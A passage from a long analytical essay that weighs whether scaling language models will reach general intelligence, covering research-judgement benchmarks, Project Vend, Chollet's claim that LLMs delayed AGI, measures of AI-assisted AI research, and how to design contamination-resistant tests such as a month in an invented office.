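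In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill wouldn't decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

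Noise can explain some of the disagreement. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best of several scores, 60%, is less than two standard errors above chance. Wang's results are therefore not good evidence that the newer models have got worse. But the gap between 60% and 77% is about three standard errors, and the newer models were much better at mathematics, so they should have closed some of it if judgement improved along with everything else.

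The larger difference is that *TasteVal* lets the model run an experiment, look at the result and revise its guess, while *TASTE* requires it to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. A poor first guess in *TasteVal* uses some computation, but the next one can be better, much as in ARC Prize's games. *TasteVal* also measures results, whereas *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who don't always agree with each other. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points on *TASTE* whenever it was right and they were wrong. That could explain a score a little below the human one, but it doesn't plausibly explain a score near 50% unless the experts' labels are no better than chance.

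So current models seem to be good at finding out which research ideas work but poor at predicting which ones will. Human researchers most need to predict well when experiments are slow or expensive. Someone planning a ten-year medical trial needs this ability more than an engineer who can run a thousand small training runs overnight.

### Running a shop

Running a business provides both quick and slow feedback, and the best-documented trials are already old. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but staff talked it into discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures largely stopped losing money. Among other things, they had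 to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

A checklist like that turns part of a judgement into something the model can check, and firms do the same for inexperienced staff. The trial gives no evidence about the models of late 2026, and its market was unusual because the customers were colleagues trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun. The shopkeeper's failures came from customers whose interests differed from the shop's, a difficulty that doesn't arise in Lean or a hidden grid puzzle.

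### Why the ability is uneven

Williams imagines a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Something like that is now true, and there are two obvious explanations. Either models generalise poorly, so skill in mathematics doesn't transfer to other tasks, or training has given them too little feedback on planning weddings.

Lean can check the proof in a mathematical paper but not the quality of its exposition. The theorem in the unique games paper is right, but the exposition is dreadful. Moshkovitz found the citations often irrelevant and the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. The written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. In each case the proof and the exposition cover the same subject and come from the same model, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't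 explain the difference in quality. Training seems a much likelier explanation, since a reward for valid proofs doesn't train a model to make them readable. A team of people using AI produced the readable proof of the related Euler result.

Moshkovitz's experience also limits how much this explanation can account for. When she asked Astra to state clearly what one part of the construction achieves, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Astra therefore had at least some ability to explain that wasn't used in the original paper.

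Some skill does carry over to work without an automatic check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several people had reported problems in it that AI models had helped them find. The draft was in ordinary mathematical English, so Lean couldn't check it. But finding errors in such a draft is still similar to checking a formal proof. Predicting which safety proposal will turn out to matter is much less similar, and the *TASTE* scores give little sign that the skill extends to it.

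Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because a system that generalised well enough wouldn't need separate feedback in every field. A person who has learned to tell a promising step from a pointless one in mathematics still has to learn about weddings, but usually manages after one or two, with only the couple's reactions as feedback. Limited generalisation is the reason a model has gaps in its ability, and feedback seems to determine where they are. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could usually also choose between two research proposals.

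Premise 4 depends largely on whether labs can create the missing feedback. The Remote Labor Index suggests either that they can for work a competent judge can assess in an afternoon, or that more skill is transferring than *TASTE* implies. We can't tell which from the scores alone. For work like Patel's examples of court cases and elections, nobody has yet found a substitute for the real outcome, so a model would have to rely on judgement learned elsewhere. The full-recipe version of the failure claim is still plausible for that kind of work, but it has become very hard to defend for mathematics.

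## Whether the focus on language models delays general intelligence

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers kept treating an early success as evidence that the whole project would succeed, and he called this the first-step fallacy. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) repeats his own brother's comparison of the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon.

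Dreyfus had seen earlier attempts to extend simple systems fail. In the 1960s and early 1970s, programmers built "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which only a few features mattered, and assumed that the same techniques would extend to common sense. By Dreyfus's account, nobody managed to extend them. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks went from insect-like robots straight to Cog, a humanoid intended to speak, handle objects and explore. Cog achieved none of its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on the project, told Dreyfus that the team had been making progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected. Dreyfus replied that if this were true, someone would have continued the project.

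LLMs have had a much longer run of success than Cog, but it would still be a fallacy to infer that they will reach general intelligence, since an approach can improve steadily until it reaches its limit. Success at tasks the approach was never expected to manage would be better evidence, and some of the results of 2026 in games and mathematics are of this kind. Early failure can mislead as well. Dreyfus (2012) wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that there was no reason to think AI research was making progress at all. In the same year, Sutskever and two colleagues built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won much of the field over to deep learning.

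The fallacy is relevant only to the claim that scaling language models will fail. Even if scaling does fail, it would delay general intelligence only if the resources it uses would otherwise have gone to an approach that works.

### Five to ten years

In June 2024, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had delayed AGI by several years, "probably like 5-10", because it had caused labs to stop publishing frontier research and had set off a wave of hype in which LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called LLMs an off-ramp on the path to AGI. He said that in 2015 or 2016, about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they explored more directions.

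These reasons don't easily support an estimate of five or ten years. ChatGPT had been out for only a year and a half when Chollet spoke, so even if all other research had stopped on the day of its release, that research would have lost only a year and a half. A five-year delay would require a complete halt until late 2027, and a ten-year delay a halt until late 2032. A partial slowdown would have to last longer. The delay could be greater if the boom did lasting damage, for instance by driving out people who never returned, but Chollet didn't argue this. His estimate makes more sense as a forecast that the distortion would continue for many years.

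The comparison with 2015, taken literally, also counts against Chollet. If every AI researcher was exploring new directions then and only one in a hundred does so now, a field a thousand times larger still has ten times as many explorers. Chollet could reply that the field would have grown a lot without ChatGPT, and that explorers achieve less when investors, reviewers and colleagues are all interested in something else. The disagreement is then about whether progress depends on the number of explorers or on their share of the field, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

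### People and money

The clearest case of LLMs displacing another approach is at Google. According to Transformer, DeepMind's early research was largely about reinforcement learning, and DeepMind and Google Brain scrambled to change direction after OpenAI's success with ChatGPT. Silver left DeepMind in 2026 to continue working on reinforcement learning at his own company.

Chollet also said that a popular method shapes what researchers work on. A benchmark catches on when one group makes a breakthrough and others try to beat it. This didn't happen with ARC because it was too hard for existing methods. Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with Chollet, found that very few people he asked had heard of the test. A young researcher who needs results is safer working on a problem on which LLMs already make some progress.

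Since then, investors have put a good deal of money into alternatives. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Silver's company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). World Labs raised $1 billion, and Odyssey raised $310 million. Odyssey's backers include Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Chollet and Knoop's company, Ndea, is much smaller, with a team of 15, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*.

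The four large rounds total about $3.4 billion. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, so LLMs still attract far more. But AMI raised its billion without any plans for revenue, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to get funding. This makes it difficult to argue that LLMs have left no funding for other approaches.

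Counting Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would raise the total a great deal. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites an estimate that SSI had raised $7 billion before July 2026, which is over $200 million for each of the 33 people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. That month Nvidia agreed to invest more, an amount news organisations put at $5 billion. It is unclear whether SSI is an alternative to LLMs, because its research is secret and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that its first product might be a language model.

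Most of the money for AMI, Ineffable and World Labs arrived in 2026. Chollet may therefore have been right about the years just after ChatGPT, when the focus on language models may have delayed the alternatives by two or three years.

### Chips that suit one design

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers, by the 1960s and applied it to image recognition by 1989, but the field didn't widely accept deep networks until decades later.

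The reason was largely the chips. An ordinary processor (CPU) handles instructions more or less one after another and spends much of its time moving data to and from memory. A neural network needs huge matrix multiplications, which consist of many small, independent sums. Graphics chips (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and films, do many of these sums at the same time. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

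Software also held back neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. Symbolic AI dominated from the 1960s to the mid-1980s partly because it fitted these languages.

This history is the best precedent for the delay claim, because researchers favored a popular approach and neglected the one that eventually succeeded. But even with more researchers, the field could not have trained deep networks without suitable chips. The video game market ended the delay by creating demand for those chips, and it would have done so however AI researchers had divided their time.

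Hooker feared that hardware was again favouring one approach, this time neural networks. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had customers. Capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects from any angle, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. In 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, Hooker also compared the race for bigger networks to building a ladder to the moon. She conceded that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

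Researchers have some influence over chips too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would help create a market for it.

Today's chips may not hold back the best-known alternatives to LLMs. LeCun's JEPA and Silver's trial-and-error learners are neural networks, so they need the same matrix multiplications as LLMs. World Labs (2026) spent a year adapting its models to AMD's GPUs and then agreed to join AMD. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia's investment should give SSI ten times its present computing power within twelve months. Hooker's worry applies more to ideas that are very different from neural networks. Searching through possible programs, which Chollet favours, may be one, though Case and Danger's search program needed so little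 computation that chips can hardly have held it back.

### Secrecy

Chollet's complaint about publication has held up better. Knoop said in the same interview that the papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini left out technical details, although both companies had relied on the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, which was published openly. When labs keep their methods secret, they repeat each other's work, and outsiders can't learn from their failures. Chollet said that the big labs had tried ARC and published nothing because their results were bad.

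It is less clear that OpenAI caused the secrecy. Hooker notes that chip companies guard their research because a leak can put a firm out of business. AI labs would probably have become secretive as soon as any approach made a lot of money, and SSI is at least as closed as the companies that sell LLMs. Secrecy also slows work on LLMs. It is a good reason to think commercial competition delays AGI, but a weaker reason to blame the focus on LLMs.

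### What a successor would inherit

Spending on LLMs has also paid for things that another method could use, above all data centres and their computers. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, most of it spent scaling up. If somebody invents a better method in 2030, any leading lab could quickly use it to train a model on the scale of the human brain.

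If the time saved is close to five years, it offsets the low end of Chollet's estimate of the delay. The saving would be smaller for a method that needs different chips or must learn from robot data that nobody has collected yet.

A successor might also use LLMs as components. Chollet gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Jack Cole had scored about 35% on ARC with a small language model and the test-time training that Nvidia's team later used. Chollet said that handwritten program search typically combines 100 to 200 basic operations, whereas an LLM supplies millions of learned building blocks but combines them only shallowly. He expected the best results from a method between the two. If he is right, work on LLMs contributes directly to the approach he prefers, which counts against calling LLMs an off-ramp.

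Alexander then estimates how soon a new method might arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which the wait for the next advance will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. In its usual mathematical form, if $T$ years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

He dates LLMs to 2017, so $T = 9$. This gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five.

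These estimates are very loose. Alexander's list has no advances between 1967 and 2010. Somebody applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of an advance by 1985, and only a 21% chance of none before 2010. Alexander thinks the next wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast. But he is arguing against people who dismiss the dangers of AI because they expect LLMs to fail. A short wait wouldn't rule out a delay caused by the focus on language models, since an advance that arrives in 2029 could have arrived in 2025 in a more varied field.

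One step in Alexander's argument even supports Chollet. He writes that leading labs won't risk new methods while scaling LLMs still produces results. He considers this harmless because once scaling stalls, the labs will need only a few months to try the proposals they already have. But LLMs might keep improving for years on everything the labs measure without gaining the missing ability, which is roughly what Sutskever expects. In that case, the labs would see no stall that prompted them to try other methods.

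AI labs are also researching alternatives to scaling current language models. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study new architectures, and Google DeepMind and Meta are working on world models.

### AI that does AI research

LLMs might also help to find the missing idea. Three companies published figures on this in late 2026: Anthropic in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, OpenAI in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and Google DeepMind in findings that Decrypt reported in October. They measure different things:

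| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Share of research tasks given to agents, each worth two to four hours of a person's time, that the agents finished unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
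| Google DeepMind | Rate at which its models improved on an internal capability index | No significant speed-up |

Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, not a gain in speed. Even if Claude did its part instantly, people would still do the other 74%, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). In the model Tadepalli uses, where progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55, this would speed up progress by about 18% if computation stayed the same. The effect could be larger, because people also use Claude in the work they lead, or smaller, if Claude does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

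OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Nobody would ask an agent to invent a new learning method in four hours, but inventing one might take hundreds of four-hour experiments.

Google DeepMind's index is the most relevant measure here because it tracks how fast the models improve. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the index rose at its usual rate. That steady rate is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since an 18% gain would be hard to detect over a few months. It fits less well with an interview published in late November, in which DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor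 in recent gains.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is an argument against runaway progress, but even a much weaker loop could make up for a few years lost to the focus on language models.

The type of help language models give researchers matters as much as the amount. In the *TasteVal* and *TASTE* tests, models were good at running experiments to find out which ideas work and poor at judging untested proposals. They should therefore be useful if people can test the missing idea in a small network, and much less useful if its benefit appears only in a very large one. Jeff Dean and three other former leaders of Google's AI work have raised $1.2 billion from investors for a company whose AI will run experiments, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff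 Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*.

### When the delay claim would be true

Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. If none is missing, the focus on LLMs has delayed AGI only if another approach would have reached it faster, and no other approach has yet produced a system that can handle a comparable range of tasks.

If an idea is missing, some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that finding the idea takes 12 units of research, that a varied field without an LLM boom does one unit a year, and that it then needs five years to build enough computers. AGI arrives after 17 years. Now suppose that the boom halves research on the missing idea but builds the computers in the meantime:

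| With the LLM boom | Years to AGI | Compared with no boom |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs give no help with research | 24 | 7 years later |
| LLMs make research 1.35 times as fast after four years | 19 | 2 years later |
| LLMs make research twice as fast after four years | 14 | 3 years sooner |

If LLMs gave no help at all, Chollet's estimate would look about right. The break-even point is a speed-up of about 1.5 times. That is slightly more than Anthropic's 26% share implies, and that share was under 1% six months earlier.

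The assumption that the boom halves other research matters just as much. Even if LLMs give no help, the boom causes a delay in this example only if it cuts work on the missing idea by more than 29%. A cut of that size is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when Google was redirecting its labs towards LLMs. It is much less plausible for 2026, when LeCun and Silver can each raise a billion dollars without a product, unless neither they nor their investors have thought of the missing idea.

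## How to design a task that tells generalisation from surface competence

Much of the dispute over LLMs persists because a model can pass most tests either by generalising or by having trained on similar tasks. A result helps settle the dispute only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other.

Suppose the bookkeeper is trying out a new model and thinks it equally likely that it generalises or that it only copes with familiar cases. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities:

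$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{surface}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{surface})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{surface})}$$

An evaluator starts out 50% confident that a model generalises. If a generalising system passes a task 90% of the time and a surface-competent one 60%, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, and she should be 60% confident that the model generalises. If the surface-competent system passes only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9, and she should be 90% confident. It takes six passes on the first kind of task to outweigh one on the second, and the six must be independent, because six tests that share a loophole provide about as much evidence as one.

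The same rule applies to failures. On the easier task, a general system fails 10% of the time and a surface-competent one 40%, so a failure divides the odds that the model is general by 4, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.5. An easy test is therefore more informative when a model fails it, which is why critics of scaling can argue more from silly mistakes than defenders can from high marks.

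The 60% rises as developers train on material similar to the test questions, so a test can lose its value even if nobody leaks a question.

### Keeping answers and practice out of training

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close imitations of it, in a model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human players' moves. The ARC Prize Foundation released it to show how little a score on published material can mean.

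Secret questions stop that trick, but a model can still practise the format. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the result knowledge overfitting and argue that it requires new kinds of benchmark. Using questions newer than the training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tests a language model on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that aired after its training ended, and treats this as a test of generalisation beyond the training data. The model can't have memorised those clues. But a surface-competent system could still do well, because the show has used the same style for decades and a new clue may ask about an old topic, such as Napoleon.

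The tasks should be unlike anything published, and the examiner should choose them at random after the developers have frozen the model. The lab then can't aim its training at the chosen subject, whether that is ship insurance or beekeeping records.

### Knowing what the model knew

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether a language model could discover zero. To control the model's prior experience, they built it themselves. They turned the numerals in a large collection of web text into words, removed documents with mathematical symbols, and trained a network the size of GPT-2 on the rest. Then they taught it sums with the digits 1 to 9, such as $4+9-8+8=13$, and tested it on sums like $3-3=0$. The digit 0 had appeared in training only at the end of answers such as 10.

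Zeng and colleagues' models failed when zero was withheld from their training data but coped when a different digit was withheld, so the problem was with zero and not just with a gap in the data. Performance improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples of zero, and networks that had first learned English needed about half as many examples as those that hadn't. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown the improvement or the difference between networks, which is a good reason to record how much practice a system uses, as Chollet's measure also requires.

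Even here, we don't fully know the model's prior experience. Because the filter turned numerals into words, the text could still contain phrases like "zero percent". A fair human score is also hard to define. According to Zeng and colleagues, people took more than 2,400 years to get from a Babylonian placeholder to a definition of zero as a number, so most adults who had never encountered the idea would presumably fail as well.

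Many tests compare a familiar task with an altered version, but the alteration may make the task harder for everyone. A well-designed test therefore includes a person or model for whom the altered version is the familiar one. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*. They took common-sense questions about everyday activities and used Claude to rewrite them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B, a modern model, dropped from 66.2% to 54.0% on the rewritten questions. Two of the three models trained only on old text gained nearly four points, and the third hardly changed. If the new versions had simply been harder, those models should have dropped too.

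A surface-competent system can also improve with practice, by picking up the quirks of one task. To detect this, the examiner needs a second task that follows the same principle but looks different. A system that learned the principle will start the second task ahead of one that learned only the quirks, which will have to learn almost everything again.

Human participants need the same information as the model and the same chance to take notes or write programs. The examiner has to publish the harness, because it greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games. Critics and defenders of scaling should both write down their predictions before the test. Otherwise, critics can attribute any success to training data that covered the task, and defenders can say that next year's model will fix any failure.

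### Einstein without Einstein

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said a system that did this would be AGI.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that an LLM could do the deductions if given Einstein's premises, but that it is "structurally incapable" of forming those premises itself. Zahavy says there were too few observations to generalise from, and that the premises can't be reached by deduction. This suggests two tests, one that supplies the premises and one that supplies only the observations. Zahavy should expect an LLM to pass the first and fail the second.

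The nearest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, summarises a report in *Nature* on this and similar projects. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Mostly it imitated the language of old physics without making progress. Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Its failure even with this hint fits a simpler explanation than Zahavy's, that the model was weak.

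The other date-limited models are weak too. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues built a smaller one, TypewriterLM, from text published between 1700 and 1913. They tested both models on events from before each model's cutoff date. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Models that reproduce so little of the history in their training text are unlikely to produce a theory that replaces Newton's.

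The odds formula shows that such failures are weak evidence. Suppose a model this size has a 1% chance of deriving relativity if the LLM recipe produces real generalisation, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. A success would multiply the odds that the recipe produces real generalisation by ten. A failure would multiply them by $0.99/0.999$, or about 0.991, which leaves them almost unchanged.

A stronger model is hard to build because old text is limited. Levine and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens. They estimate that this is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but it is a small fraction of what recent open models train on. Old text also has to be transcribed from scans. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation.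 Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

Post-training can introduce modern influences into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training TypewriterLM on answers made almost entirely of words from the historical passage in question. That keeps the model in period, but it is very different from the reinforcement learning that modern models get. An Einstein test of the full training process, including reinforcement learning, would need many checkable problems from before 1911.

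Later text can also leak into the training data. Talkie can produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to library records that give the year a series began, which let later volumes through. Their leak test probably misses most leaked events, because TypewriterLM recalled something correct about only 20.3% of the events before its cutoff. It did so for 0.6% of later events. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, its training text covers roughly 3% of the later events. That may not matter for a study of Victorian manners, but a single leaked physics article could invalidate an Einstein test.

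Researchers also check a cutoff by measuring how surprising later events are to the model. Talkie's surprise rises after 1930, but a rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, found a gradual rise that began before the intended cutoff, and a similar rise in models of old text whether or not their training data stopped in 1840.

Date-limited models are better suited to smaller questions, such as whether a model trained only on text from before digital computers can learn to program. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Models with the same architecture trained on the modern web did far better. The date-limited models improved slowly with size, but their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example.

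In the best case, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and talkie wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a program that copied the line and flipped one of its three plus or minus signs at random would be right a third of the time, so it would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. The result therefore can't distinguish understanding from sign-flipping. A task could do so by using a function whose inverse needs a different structure.

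### Invented sciences and languages

Examiners can test models on invented science to avoid the problem of historical discoveries leaking into the training data. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using artificial worlds with hidden laws alongside historical tests. It points out that if models succeed at both and still produce no new physics, the obstacle may be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

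Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds for *DiscoverPhysics*. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance. Others contain invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. The model places test particles, chooses their speeds and receives slightly noisy measurements of where they go. After a fixed number of rounds, it must submit a written explanation and a program that predicts new trajectories. It passes a world only if the prediction error is below 10% and another LLM, using a human-written marking scheme, rates the explanation highly.

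The best of eleven models, all from before GPT-6 Astra, passed about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar split in a wider range of sciences, where agents beat human scientists on predictive accuracy but were well behind them on insight. Agents can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of agents in eight scientific fields which found that they ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records examined, sometimes while still getting the answer right.

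*DiscoverPhysics* meets several of the requirements. It keeps half its worlds secret, generates data on demand and includes a useful control that replaces the model's chosen experiments with random ones. The drop in score shows how much the model's choices contributed. Its weakness is that physicists have published on many strange force laws, so a model could work through the known ones without inventing anything. An LLM also judges the explanations. A second world in which the same principle takes a different form would test understanding without a judge.

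An invented language would take less work, because a program could generate the grammar and mark the translations. A related dialect would make a good second task. It would be hard to set a fair human baseline, though, because a frontier model has been trained on text about far more languages than any human tester has read about. The model might recognise a rule from Georgian or Navajo that looks new to the tester.

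### Architectures, homes and open problems

None of these tasks can show whether the architecture causes a model's failures. To find out, researchers would have to give two architectures the same data and then the same new task. If a JEPA and an LLM learned from identical video and text, and the JEPA then needed a tenth of the practice on the new task, LeCun would have much better evidence than he has now. But the design that does better at the 124 million parameters of Zeng's larger network may do worse at a trillion.

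Clearing a table in an unfamiliar house would test a system where text gives the least help. New versions of the task are also easy to create, because every kitchen is different. But if a robot drops a glass, the cause may be its gripper. The right human baseline is therefore a person steering the same robot through the same cameras. If that person can clear the table and the model can't, the hardware didn't cause the failure.

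The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence, but open problems make a poor standard test. They have no familiar version to compare with and no practice to count, and the human baseline is zero until somebody solves the problem. Labs also choose which attempts to announce. As with the Einstein test, success is strong evidence of generalisation, but failure is only very weak evidence against it.

Working for a month in an unfamiliar job is the task closest to what the two sides are arguing about. The earlier proposal to give an agent and a new employee the same several hundred jobs would be a full test if the examiner also controlled what each of them already knew.

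### A protocol: one month in an invented office

Examiners write 100 pairs of simulated offices whose customs exist nowhere else. They publish five pairs to show the format and keep the other 95 secret. In one pair, a ferry company's clients pay in cargo space, whose value depends on the tide, and a theatre's clients pay in rehearsal time, whose value depends on what is playing. The two offices look unrelated, but in both the value of a payment depends on when the office can use it.

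Each worker handles 20 cases a day without a handbook, working out what a client owes and deciding whether to remind, wait or offer new terms. The clients are programs with hidden preferences. They may take days to react, and they can leave for good. Each worker spends 15 days in one office and five in its partner office, for a total of 400 cases.

**Who takes part.** Labs hand over a frozen model and its harness, with a statement of any training on similar material, before a public lottery draws 30 pairs of offices. The system may take notes or update its own parameters during the month, but the lab may not intervene. Three copies of the system and three people start in each of the 60 offices. The people are experienced office workers from other trades, who may also take notes and write programs but may not use AI. At $5,000 each, wages for the 180 people would total $900,000.

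The first control is an extra copy of the model whose memory is erased every night. If it does as well as the other copies, the office didn't require learning, and the examiners replace that pair with a spare under a rule fixed in advance. The second control is a simple look-up program that treats each case like the most similar one it has seen. Its score measures surface competence, so nobody has to guess the second probability in the odds formula. If the program scores within 30 percentage points of people on the altered cases in a pilot, the examiners should rewrite the offices.

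**Scoring.** In the third week, a third of the cases are familiar. Another third look familiar but contain one changed fact that reverses the right decision, and the rest look new but follow a rule the worker has already met. The main score is the gap between people and the model on these altered cases, and the model passes if the gap is reliably below 10 points. The examiners also record:

- Practice: how many cases the model needs to reach the success rate that people reach by the end of the first week. The limit is twice as many as people need.
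- Transfer: how much better workers do in their five days in the second office than those who started there did in their first five. The model's gain should be at least half of people's.

Because half the workers start in each office of a pair, the transfer score needs no extra participants.

Cases from one office share the same rules, so the number of pairs matters more than the number of cases. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, 30 pairs give a standard error of $20/\sqrt{30}$, or about 3.7 points. A model as good as people would then have about an 85% chance of passing at the usual 5% error rate. A model 30 points behind would almost never pass by luck, but the offices may have a loophole that nobody has noticed, so 5% is a more realistic estimate of its chance of passing. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model is as good as people, rather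 than 30 points behind, by 17, and a failure would divide them by about 6.

Before the draw, both sides sign a list of what they will concede:

| Result | A supporter of the failure claim concedes | A critic of the failure claim concedes |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes on all three measures | The full recipe can learn unfamiliar work and generalise from it, so premise 2 is false for this kind of work | Real clients and physical work remain untested |
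| It passes on altered cases but needs far more practice than people | The recipe can generalise | It doesn't yet meet Chollet's definition of AGI, and may fail at jobs with few examples |
| It passes in the first office but gains little in the second | The model can learn on the job | What it learned was tied to one office, which supports a narrow form of premise 2 |
| It does well on familiar cases and badly on altered ones | Nothing about today's recipe, though a descendant of LLMs might still succeed | High scores on familiar work have been overstating the model's ability |
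| It stops improving while people continue to improve | The same | Today's recipe lacks an ability that ordinary jobs require |
| People also do badly | Nothing | Nothing, because the offices were too hard |

One run can't show a stall, but the 95 secret pairs are enough for three annual rounds of 30 pairs, with five left over. If the gap between people and models stayed at 30 points through all three rounds while the models improved at everything else, a critic of the failure claim would have to accept that the full-recipe version was probably right. If the gap shrank from 30 points to 15 and then to 7, a supporter could no longer cite this ability as the one that scaling doesn't improve. Neither result would be much evidence for or against the whole-lineage version unless a system that relied little on text pretraining had taken the same test.
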